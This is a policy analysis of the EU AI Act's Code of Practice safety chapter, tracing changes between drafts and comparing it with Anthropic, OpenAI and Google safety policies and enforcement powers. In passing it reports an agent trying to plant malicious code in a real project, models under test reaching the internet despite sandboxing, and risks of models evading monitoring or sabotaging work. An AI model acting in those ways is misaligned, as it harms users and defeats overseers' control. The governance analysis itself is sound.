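The rules for defining a tier became stricter in one respect. Under the March 2025 draft, a company could have defined a tier entirely by expected harm, such as €1 billion in damage. The final Code requires the definition to include model capabilities. The chairs didn't explain this change. They had already narrowed the forecasts from tiers to dangerous capabilities after participants told them that outcomes such as economic damage were harder to predict, and that argument also applies to defining tiers.

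Another change weakened the rules. The third draft required at least one tier at which the company would consider the risk unacceptable, "particularly in the absence of" suitable safeguards. Its example was a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at a cost no higher than that of human experts. The draft added that the security needed for such a model did not yet exist. The final Code requires only a tier that the model hasn't reached. A company can therefore describe a series of tiers, each with its own safeguards, without ever naming a point at which it would stop.

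Companies would also have had to write down the conditions under which they would not continue developing a model, and the steps they would take to stop and fall back on another one. During training, they would have needed procedures for spotting changes in risk that "warrant pausing development" for further assessment. The final text contains none of these requirements. If they had survived, it would be much easier to tell when the Code requires a company to pause training.

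The final Code gives companies somewhat more freedom in writing their criteria but is firmer about how they apply them. Under the third draft's Commitment, companies would use the comparison between the risk and their criteria "to inform the decision" whether to proceed. Under Measure 4.2 of the final Code, they will proceed only if they have found the risks acceptable.

### Outside testers and the exceptions

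The requirement for outside testing remained from the second draft to the final Code, but its scope and exceptions kept changing.

In response to the second draft, participants told the chairs that there weren't enough mature organisations to carry out the evaluations, and some objected to evaluators who wouldn't agree to protect trade secrets. The third draft therefore delayed the requirement until 2 November 2025 and let companies reject evaluators who refused to protect confidential information. Companies also disliked the second draft's demand for "non-restrictive access to deployed models". The chairs replied that access through an online programming interface (API) was enough, and that companies could set stricter conditions for the more sensitive versions.

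The final Code dropped the grace period, extended the public call for evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days, and added the model's chain of thought to what outsiders can examine after release. It also no longer reserves free access for non-commercial research.

In other respects, outside checks became weaker between March and July:

- **Narrower scope.** The third draft required independent outsiders to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". The final Code only requires model evaluations. An outsider now tests what the model can do but has no guaranteed role in judging how likely harm is, or whether the company's scenarios make sense.
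- **Longer delays.** A company could originally hold back an evaluator's findings for at most 30 days, unless publication would significantly increase the risk. It now has 30 business days. For a weakness reported on 2 August 2027, the normal limit has moved from 1 September to 13 September.
- **No recognised evaluators.** The third draft let companies choose evaluators whom the AI Office had recognised, and the final text doesn't mention this route. The AI Office's work in 2026 on scoring evaluators could lead to something similar.

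The biggest change was to the exception for models that resemble earlier ones, which had two versions in the third draft. A "safely derived model" had to come directly from an earlier one, for example through fine-tuning or compression, and the company could reuse much of the earlier risk analysis. A "similarly safe" model could have any origin, but it was exempt only from the external assessment before release. In the box on safely derived models, the chairs warned that too broad a definition of similar models "would potentially open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

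The final Code, from July, merged the two into the "similarly safe or safer model", which can be of any origin. This status now also frees a company from giving outsiders free access after release and, if it applies to every identified risk, from the six-monthly report and the published summary. A new sentence lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. In the March version, a similarly safe model's scores all had to be equal or lower. The chairs already saw the danger of the chain of small steps described earlier, which would have been much harder to justify under that wording.

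The final Code makes the exception stricter by applying it risk by risk. A company is also no longer assumed to understand another developer's fully open-source model well enough to use it as a reference. The test is now whether the company has all the information that a full assessment would require.

### Security targets

The second draft prescribed specific security measures, and participants complained that it was too rigid. In March 2025 the chairs instead required companies to reach at least level 3 on RAND's scale, meaning protection against well-resourced non-state attackers. Companies could choose how to reach it, and the text listed measures only as examples. A company that reasonably foresaw attacks from RAND's next category, which covers state agencies, also had to research and introduce protections in line with level 4.

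The final Code drops the level numbers from its rules, though the minimum attacker is much the same. It replaces the explicit step up to level 4 with a vaguer duty to consider "other expected threat actors". Measures that were only illustrations are now the default, and a company has to justify departing from one. An inspector can now check more individual measures, but a company can more easily argue that it doesn't need to prepare for attacks by a state.

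The final Code also requires companies to protect less. The third draft covered unreleased model weights and "associated assets", which meant algorithmic insights, training data and training code. Commitment 6 now covers the models and their physical infrastructure. This seems a mistake, because someone who steals a method for training a model at a tenth of the usual cost can do nearly as much harm as someone who steals the model. Companies still have good commercial reason to protect their methods, but the final Code doesn't require it.

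### What the public may read

Publication requirements narrowed at every step for which the wording is clear. The second draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, or equivalent documents, with redactions. The chairs noted that this was already common practice in the industry. The third draft required publication only "where necessary" to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which the chairs explained brought the text closer to the AI Act.

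An earlier draft required the summary of a Model Report to include the company's method of risk assessment and its reasons for releasing the model. The final text requires only a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. A reader of the summary may now learn that a company rated the cyber risk as moderate, but not how it reached that rating or why it released the model.

The chairs' legal argument is partly convincing, but it applies equally to other duties that the Code kept even though Article 55 doesn't mention them, such as forecasting future tiers. The drafters could have defended publication as a way of mitigating risk.

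The final Code requires companies to keep records for the AI Office for longer than earlier drafts did, although the public will see less of them. The second draft required companies to keep records of serious incidents for 12 months, the third for 36 months and the final Code for five years. Companies could previously have destroyed general documentation 12 months after retiring a model, but the final Code requires them to keep it for at least ten years after the model's release.

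### Whistleblowers and risk culture

The second draft summarised companies' duties under the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937. Some participants feared that the summary would diverge from the directive and create legal uncertainty, while several small companies and civil society groups wanted to keep a reference to the directive. In March 2025 the chairs moved the reference to a recital and replaced the summary with a short Commitment not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or a national authority information about systemic risks. They also wanted to protect staff at providers with fewer than 50 employees, whom participants said the directive does not cover.

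Non-retaliation is no longer a separate Commitment in the final Code. It is now the last of seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture in Measure 8.3. The new text is broader, covering any person with work-related information and naming forms of retaliation such as bad evaluations and a hostile work environment, but it is much weaker. Under the March text, a company that dismissed a whistleblower would have broken a Commitment outright. Now the AI Office would have to argue that the company had failed to promote a healthy risk culture, and the company could point to the other six indicators. The directive still protects workers wherever it applies, so the change matters most to people outside its scope.

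The rest of Measure 8.3 changed less. The third draft treated the Measure as fulfilled if a company followed certain international standards on risk management, because participants had asked for standards they could rely on. The final Measure dropped this provision, though a recital notes that signatories "may be able to rely" on international standards. The drafters also added a sign of a healthy culture: the staff who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased.

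### Pressure from both sides

Large American companies criticized the drafts early in 2025. In February, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the Code a step in the wrong direction, and Meta's Joel Kaplan said his company couldn't sign it as drafted because some requirements were unworkable. After the third draft appeared in March, CCIA Europe, an association of large technology companies, complained that the text still included burdensome external risk assessments.

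The charge that the drafts went beyond the AI Act was partly correct. The Act doesn't require companies to publish their Frameworks, and the chairs accepted this point. It doesn't require outside testing either, since recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. But the recital shows that legislators regarded outside testing as a legitimate way to meet the duty to test, and the drafters kept it in the Code.

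Critics on the other side thought the drafters had already conceded too much. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, wrote to the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They objected to making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process that month because it thought the draft did not adequately protect reliable information.

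The lawmakers were right about discrimination. The third draft had moved it off the compulsory list, so a company that foresaw no such risk could leave it out. They were only partly right about democracy, because harmful manipulation remained compulsory. The final definition of harmful manipulation mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights, possibly in response to the criticism, though the drafters didn't explain the change. Reporters Without Borders also had a point, since the third draft mentioned false content only on the looser list. The final Code treats false content similarly.

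In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had privileged access to the drafters. Oliver and colleagues list workshops for providers among the main features of the process but no equivalent for civil society, which took part through the working groups and surveys. Better access may well have helped companies, but it doesn't show that they obtained any particular change.

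The chairs' boxes usually attribute complaints to unnamed "stakeholders". The clearest exception concerns the second draft's regular checks on whether companies were following their own Frameworks. The chairs wrote that providers in particular objected to the paperwork and wanted assessments after material changes instead of at fixed intervals. The third draft removed these separate checks and any fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models.

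The final Code restored both in July, as part of the Framework review and as the six-monthly update of Model Reports. This reversed most of any concession providers had won in March.

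## How the Code compares with voluntary scaling policies

The largest AI companies already had safety policies when drafting of the Code began. The chairs sometimes defended a rule by saying it was common industry practice, while companies complained that the drafts demanded too much. Comparing the Code with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is a good way to test both claims, because all three companies signed the Code and build some of the most capable models.

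### The versions in force

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026, when the company rewrote the policy. The policy gives two standards for each of four capability thresholds. One is Anthropic's own plan, which the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other is a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. For AI that can automate research, for example, the industry recommendation calls for security that would stop even well-resourced attackers, while Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious research projects on security.

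OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI still linked to this version on 1 September 2026, when it placed GPT-6 Astra above the Critical cyber threshold. The company was already rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so parts of this comparison may soon be out of date.

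The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, was published on 17 April 2026 and centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. This version added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

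OpenAI and Anthropic keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write to meet legal requirements. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for the EU and California in May 2026, but called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, with some practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy. A gap in a voluntary policy therefore doesn't prove that the company is breaking the Code, because its Framework for the AI Office may cover what is missing.

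### The Code and the three policies side by side

The right-hand column names individual companies where their policies differ or where one is especially clear.

| Matter | The Code (July 2025) | The voluntary policies |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | CBRN harm, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and any others the company finds | Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research. OpenAI: its three Tracked Categories. Google: CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
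| Who sets thresholds | The company, which must make them measurable and justify them to the AI Office | The company |
| Safety margin | Compulsory, but the company chooses its size | Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in 2024; Google uses early-warning tests |
| Forecasts | Estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Anthropic sets public goals for its safeguards, but doesn't have to estimate when it will cross a threshold |
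| External evaluation | Outside tests before release for each risk, with two exceptions | Anthropic must have its risk report reviewed only in certain cases; Google involves outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| Security | Protection at least against non-state attackers and insiders, with a list of measures | Anthropic maintains its existing "ASL-3" protections; Google has a named security level for misuse risks |
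| Reporting to a regulator | The full Framework and a Model Report for each model | Anthropic's unredacted report goes to its board, an independent trust and at least 200 employees |
| Publication | Summaries, and only where necessary | Anthropic publishes a redacted risk report every three to six months |
| Incident reporting | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Anthropic has a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy, but no deadlines for telling the authorities about incidents |
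| Amendment | Signatories must sign a new version of the Code; they can change their own Frameworks but must explain why | The company can change its policy; Anthropic needs its board's approval |
| Consequence of breach | The AI Office can enforce the Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Internal measures and damage to the company's reputation |

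The fines in the last row are for breaches of the AI Act, not of the Code. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it has weakened its evidence that it complies with Article 55.

### What the drafters took over

The Code's central procedure closely resembles what these companies were already doing. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force when the Code appeared, allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had introduced the stronger safeguards and assessed it again. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 have the same logic of tiers, safeguards and reassessment, but each company has to supply its own thresholds and safeguards.

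METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and shows that companies other than Anthropic also followed this logic. Recurring components include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, limits on release, thorough elicitation of model capabilities, regular testing and rules for updating the policy. The Code has a counterpart to each.

The Code also keeps, in a looser form, some ideas that Anthropic had tried and dropped. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute before a threshold. It also required new tests after every fourfold increase, so a model should have stayed at least a factor of 1.5 below the threshold between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine the right size. The Code requires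 a safety margin but doesn't specify how large it must be, which is a reasonable compromise because uncertainty about the right size doesn't justify having no margin.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a rule requiring it to define the tests for its next safety level before building a model at the current level. It explained that thresholds don't naturally group into single levels. Four months later, the Code required every company to define at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. The Code's rule avoids Anthropic's objection because it applies to each risk separately. A company can be in its second tier for biological weapons and its first for loss of control, and it only needs to define the next tier for each.

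Companies had also begun to check whether they followed their own rules. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the first year of its policy. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter deadline had led to rushed work.

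A signatory would have to record the same lapses in its annual Framework review. It could still lengthen a testing interval set in its own Framework, as long as it explained the change to the AI Office. But it couldn't extend the six-month deadline for updating the Model Report on its most capable model, because the Code sets that deadline.

### What the drafters added

#### Risks the companies had left out

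When the Code appeared in July 2025, none of the three policies had a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed its persuasion category three months earlier, and Anthropic's policy still has no such threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one in September, two months after the Code required tiers for this risk.

Google's policy has moved towards the Code in other ways. The September version added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable, which Commitment 4 covers. It also addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, the same three verbs the Code uses to define loss of control. The April 2026 version concerns severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", a term from the AI Act. For misuse risks, it starts from level 2 on RAND's security scale and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers,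 the two groups that every Security Goal under the Code must include. Google may have had other reasons for each change, but together they suggest that it adapted its policy to the Code.

Anthropic's policy has a bigger gap because it sets no threshold for cyber offence. The company reserves the policy for the most extreme catastrophes, such as existential threats, and handles other risks through its usage rules and other research. That seems too narrow for a company whose model was behind the most serious case at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real project. Under the Code, Anthropic needs measurable tiers for cyber offence and manipulation in its separate Framework.

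#### Acceptable risk and justified risk

The Code also requires a company to justify the overall risk from a model, not just each risk separately. Anthropic's rewritten policy now requires an overall assessment too, in which Anthropic must explain whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". Under the Code, a company must instead decide whether the risks are acceptable, and Commitment 4 doesn't mention benefits.

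This difference may be smaller in practice. A company could write into its criteria that it accepts somewhat more biological risk from a model that is very useful for medicine, since the Code doesn't define what is acceptable. But it would have to do so before assessing the model and defend the trade-off to the AI Office. Under Anthropic's policy, people with a commercial interest in the outcome can weigh the risks and benefits when the model is ready and the benefits of releasing it look most attractive.

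#### A reader with powers

The other additions mostly give someone outside the company a way to check its work. The AI Office receives an unredacted Framework, forecasts of future capabilities, test results with random samples, and incident reports by fixed dates. Anthropic lets at least 200 employees read its unredacted risk report. This is a useful safeguard because any of them could notice a misleading claim, but they can't fine the company or order it to withdraw a model.

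Outside review matters most where a policy is vague. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the document's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The Code doesn't specify a level of certainty either, and its requirement that safeguards be "sufficiently robust" is hardly clearer. But a signatory must describe each safeguard's limitations and explain its safety margin to the AI Office, which can reject the explanation.

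The Code's model also divides responsibility further than Anthropic's policy does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions, oversees the policy's implementation, and is among those who receive reports of breaches. The Code's detailed model assigns risk management and the monitoring of it to different executives. Anthropic has some protection against the officer's conflict of interest, since staff can also report to an executive outside the officer's line of command and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. It also commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The AI Office might accept this arrangement as equivalent, but Anthropic would have to justify it.

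### What the companies promise and the Code doesn't require

#### Thresholds with content

The Code requires companies to set risk thresholds but doesn't set any itself. The voluntary policies at least describe dangers specifically enough for readers to debate them. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers those that could cause harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold if a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

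Nobody can test this threshold directly, but someone who thinks the real danger begins earlier, say with a team that has only $100,000, can point to the published wording they dispute. Under the Code, the corresponding definition may appear only in a confidential Framework.

#### Automated AI research

All three policies treat the automation of AI research as a separate category. The final Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk, but among the four specified risks it appears only under loss of control. The separate category matters because a model could do the work of a whole research department while people remained fully in control of it. This could make all the other risks arrive sooner, perhaps before the company had built safeguards against them.

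The automation of AI research is hard to measure, as Anthropic's repeated revisions to its threshold show. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in "effective" scale. Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one, so the yearly gain becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

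The July 2026 revision excludes a case that many people would probably expect the threshold to cover. Suppose that progress would have slowed from a ninefold yearly gain to a threefold one without AI, and that AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. Automation has then made progress twice as fast as it would have been. Anthropic still wouldn't treat the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace hasn't increased. This is defensible if the main worry is runaway acceleration, but less so if the worry is that a company depends on AI systems to build and check their successors, which would be true here too.

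The Code mostly leaves these definitional problems to the companies. A signatory could define its loss-of-control tiers entirely by a model's ability to evade monitoring and never measure how much research the model does. OpenAI includes self-improvement in its loss-of-control tiers for the EU, but the Code doesn't clearly require other signatories to do so.

#### Named security levels

The final Code removed RAND's security level numbers from its rules, but the companies still use named levels. Google publishes its level for misuse risks, so an expert can ask whether it fits the capabilities of Google's latest model. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly RAND's level 4 once AI can help a well-funded team design novel weapons or can automate research, but its own plan doesn't promise that level.

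The protection a named security level provides depends on what the level requires. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger of biological misuse came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards. This argument is plausible for one theft by one employee, but a stolen model can spread to any number of people. Two months later, the Code made insider threats part of every company's Security Goal.

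#### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The promise covers automated research and sabotage by misaligned models. The Code has no equivalent, because it requires the first Model Report only when a model reaches the market.

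The difference in timing can be large. If a company found on 1 March 2027 that an internal model was much better at sabotage than its earlier models, the public would get an analysis by 31 March under Anthropic's policy. If the company started selling the model on 1 October, the AI Office could receive its first report on it under the Code that day, after seven months in which the model may have worked on the company's own codebase.

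#### Review of the whole argument

Outside evaluators under the Code test the model, while Anthropic's external reviewers would assess the company's reasoning, its estimate of the overall risk and its decisions to withhold information, and then publish their findings. Anthropic's approach is more useful in one respect, because a company can run good tests and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

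Anthropic also has a stricter idea of independence than the Code. It wants to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on "Anthropic and similar companies". An evaluator that earns a third of its income from each of three AI developers might pass the Code's test, because it could survive losing any one of them, but it would fail Anthropic's because a reputation for harsh judgements could drive away all its customers.

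Anthropic must have an external review only if its independent trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Otherwise it only aims to make such reviews routine. The Code requires narrower outside tests, but it already requires them for each new model and each identified risk, unless one of its two exceptions applies.

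#### More for the public to read

Anthropic must publish its risk reports and note each redaction. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the case on misaligned models into eight numbered claims and has a section on the limitations of the analysis. The Code guarantees only the AI Office access to this kind of argument.

### Looking for precedents in company documents

The most systematic test of how closely the Code follows industry practice used its third draft, before the text was final. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling, Yang, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure under the draft's 16 safety and security Commitments. The documents included safety frameworks and model cards (documents in which developers describe a model).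 For most measures, at least five companies had published relevant passages.

Stelling and colleagues warned that their results don't show legal compliance, and they took no position on the merits of the Code or the company policies. The warning matters because a passage in a company policy can be relevant to one of the Code's measures without being as strict. For example, Google's policy of involving outside parties "where required or appropriate" is a precedent for external testing, but Google could follow it and have no external tests in a given year. The Code requires a signatory either to have external tests or to explain which exception applies.

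The count also depends on which companies are in the sample. Five companies are fewer than half of a sample of more than a dozen, and the leading developers publish the longest documents, so the same few may supply most of the passages. A practice shared by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be common among the largest companies but might be new to a smaller European developer. Public documents also show what a company has promised, and it may do more or less in practice.

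The final Code has since dropped or narrowed some of the draft's measures and tightened others, and Anthropic has replaced the policy that was in force in April 2025. Anthropic's promise there to have safeguards ready before proceeding would have been a clear precedent at the time, but under the current policy it makes that promise only in limited circumstances.

METR's comparison covers newer policies, though it also predates the current versions from Anthropic and Google. Seven of its twelve companies have signed the Safety and Security chapter: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Meta, Nvidia, Naver, G42 and Magic have published policies but haven't signed the chapter. Mistral AI has signed the Code but isn't on METR's list. If it makes a model with systemic risk, it may therefore have to write its framework from scratch, while its American competitors could largely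 adapt their existing policies.

Meta refused to sign the Code although it has its own policy with capability thresholds, so it probably doesn't object to the basic idea of such thresholds. It complained that the Code goes beyond the AI Act, but a requirement can do that without going beyond industry practice. Outside testing, for example, goes beyond the wording of Article 55 but is common among leading developers.

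### Does the Code merely codify industry practice?

The Code's structure makes a strong case that it largely formalizes existing voluntary scaling policies. In July 2025, several companies already had most of the Code's procedures in place, often in more concrete language. The Code's definition of "best practice" refers to what providers accept as best. On this view, the leading developers gave up little by signing and gained a lighter administrative burden for work they were already doing.

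The case that the Code merely describes industry practice is much weaker on content. Its requirements for measurable tiers for manipulation and loss of control, forecasts, fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, and an unredacted report for each model went beyond the policies of at least some of the three leading companies, and often all three. Google also seems to have started following the manipulation rule only after the Code introduced it, which suggests the Code did more than describe existing practice.

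Even where the Code copies a practice exactly, it makes the practice harder to abandon. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI dropped its promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk in its 2025 revision. Anthropic ended its unconditional commitment to adequate safeguards after concluding that pausing alone could leave the world less safe if careless competitors carried on. Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy to keep what had worked and correct its shortcomings.

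Both companies were free to make these changes. A signatory can also rewrite its Framework, but it can't remove the requirement in Measure 4.2 to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. To avoid that requirement, it would have to stop relying on the Code and show compliance with the Act another way.

The Code therefore keeps an approach that Anthropic, one of the approach's main inventors, has partly moved away from. Anthropic's worry about pausing while competitors continue is less of a concern where those competitors have the same legal duties, and the company says third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into effect.

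#### The risk of two sets of documents

Comparing only voluntary policies can miss weaknesses in a company's separate legal documents. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for supplementing its voluntary policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. He also objects that the rewritten policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

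His second criticism is largely right, although Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly in the lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it can't yet match. If his first criticism is also right, and the document is the company's whole Framework for the EU, it would be hard to reconcile with the Code, because Measures 1.1 and 4.2 also cover models used only inside the company. The confidential version may contain more than the public one.

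Companies have a reason to keep their Frameworks separate from their voluntary policies. Anything they put in a Framework becomes a rule that the AI Office can check, so lawyers will prefer to leave ambitious promises in the voluntary policy. The Code's definitions partly counteract this. If several developers publish the same stronger safeguard in their voluntary policies, it becomes evidence of best practice, and the AI Office can ask why a company's Framework falls short of it. This may also discourage companies from publishing such promises, or lead them to describe their plans as goals, as Anthropic now does in the public roadmap for its safety work.

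## What signatories have published and how the AI Office checks it

Outsiders learn about companies' compliance with the Code mostly from documents the companies chose to publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a framework that covers the four specified systemic risks, and OpenAI has linked its document to the Code most explicitly.

### Three public frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its confidential framework, in May 2026, almost ten months after the duties for new models began. The confidential version may be older.

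Much of the summary follows the Code closely. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also promises a plan to correct any lapses it finds in its annual review. It counts the 12 months for this review from the date the Code took effect, rather than from a particular model's release.

In three places, however, OpenAI's public wording is looser than the Code:

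- **Updates.** OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the Model Report for its most capable models every six months. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Under the Code, this exception applies only if the model's propensities and affordances haven't changed either. A model that gains access to a web browser without becoming more capable could therefore slip through.
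- **Outside testers.** OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators. The Code requires outside tests of each systemic risk before release, unless one of its two exceptions applies.
- **Internal use.** The summary covers models that OpenAI uses only internally "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Measure 4.2 has no such limit.

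The confidential Framework may be stricter on all three points. The summary also contains no forecast of when a model will reach the next tier, and it doesn't name the attackers that OpenAI's security must withstand.

OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of its models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. The subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The public framework doesn't explain whether that board can stop a release that the parent company wants. If it can't, the AI Office should ask who can, because Commitment 8 requires the people responsible for a risk to have the means to manage it.

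Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Its announcement listed the risks covered as cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic was describing the framework as also covering harmful manipulation and serving SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The Code is the most likely reason Anthropic added manipulation, since SB 53 doesn't require companies to address it. Anthropic also describes a tiered system for these risks, so the compliance framework may fill gaps in its voluntary policy.

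Google's closest equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. In it, Google asks whether new capabilities could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting a model's risks, which is almost word for word the Code's test for updating a Model Report. Google also states its decision rule more clearly than many companies do, treating a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels.

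Google's rule for models that do reach a level fits the Code less well. Google may treat its security as adequate if it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities, or if the benefits of publishing the model's parameters outweigh the risks. The Code requires every company to protect its models at least against non-state attackers and insiders, however weak its competitors' security is. Its exemption for models less capable than one that is available for download wouldn't cover a new frontier model. Google may have stricter rules in the Framework it sends to the AI Office.

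For individual models, the companies rely on the kinds of documents they published before the Code, such as system cards. Google DeepMind publishes safety reports on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and says these reports contain its mitigation plans and the full results of its evaluations.

It is not clear whether Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft and xAI wrote summaries for the Code in addition to their voluntary policies. Smaller signatories that have no model with systemic risk have nothing to publish under this chapter.

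### OpenAI's account of July 2026

OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules. The document describes how the company had prepared for them and presents its work under the Code as a continuation of what it was already doing.

OpenAI cites its testing before release, its system cards, the outside experts in its Red Teaming Network, and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The company says its Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework together turn its principles into practical decisions on matters such as safeguards, model reporting, security and incident response. It also says it cooperates with the American and British government bodies that test AI models, and with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

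OpenAI's main example of governance that adapts is cybersecurity. It argues that the abilities that help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities can also help attackers, so it gives its most advanced cyber models to vetted defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Since May 2026 it has worked with EU and national cyber agencies, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure to extend this access in Europe. The Code lists a similar measure, staged access for vetted users, as an example of a safeguard.

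Much of the rest concerns a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which OpenAI also endorsed. The company attaches information about origin to its images and adds watermarks in case that information gets lost. It is extending both to audio.

The account is more useful as a guide to OpenAI's processes than as evidence that they work. It contains no test results, risk estimates or conclusions about any particular model. It lists incident response as one of its areas but doesn't mention the intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had acknowledged ten days earlier. A short explanation of how the intrusion had changed OpenAI's risk assessment would have been more informative.

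### What outsiders can't see

The full Frameworks and Model Reports go only to the AI Office. The public therefore can't check the forecasts, the confidential parts of the tier definitions, the size of the safety margins or the random samples from evaluations. It also can't see whether a company delivered a report late, or whether the AI Office has ever sent a Framework back for improvement.

Researchers are therefore mostly limited to comparing public documents, from which they learn little about what happens inside the company. In its framework of 28 May 2026, OpenAI stated that it runs its models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning outgoing connections are limited. At about the same time, one of its internal teams noticed that models under test were reaching the internet. Nobody outside the company could have known that the published description was inaccurate in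 practice.

The AI Office is in a better position, but it couldn't have learned this from a Framework alone either. It has to request records or run tests to find out whether a company follows its Framework.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The Act provides several steps, from questions to fines.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a model provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, each request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

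If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise it. It may bring in outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the text adopted in 2024, it can demand new safeguards only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The AI Office therefore can't rely on a badly written Model Report alone, and may have to test the model before it can insist on new safeguards. The Commission can also talk to the provider first and make any commitments the provider offers legally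 binding.

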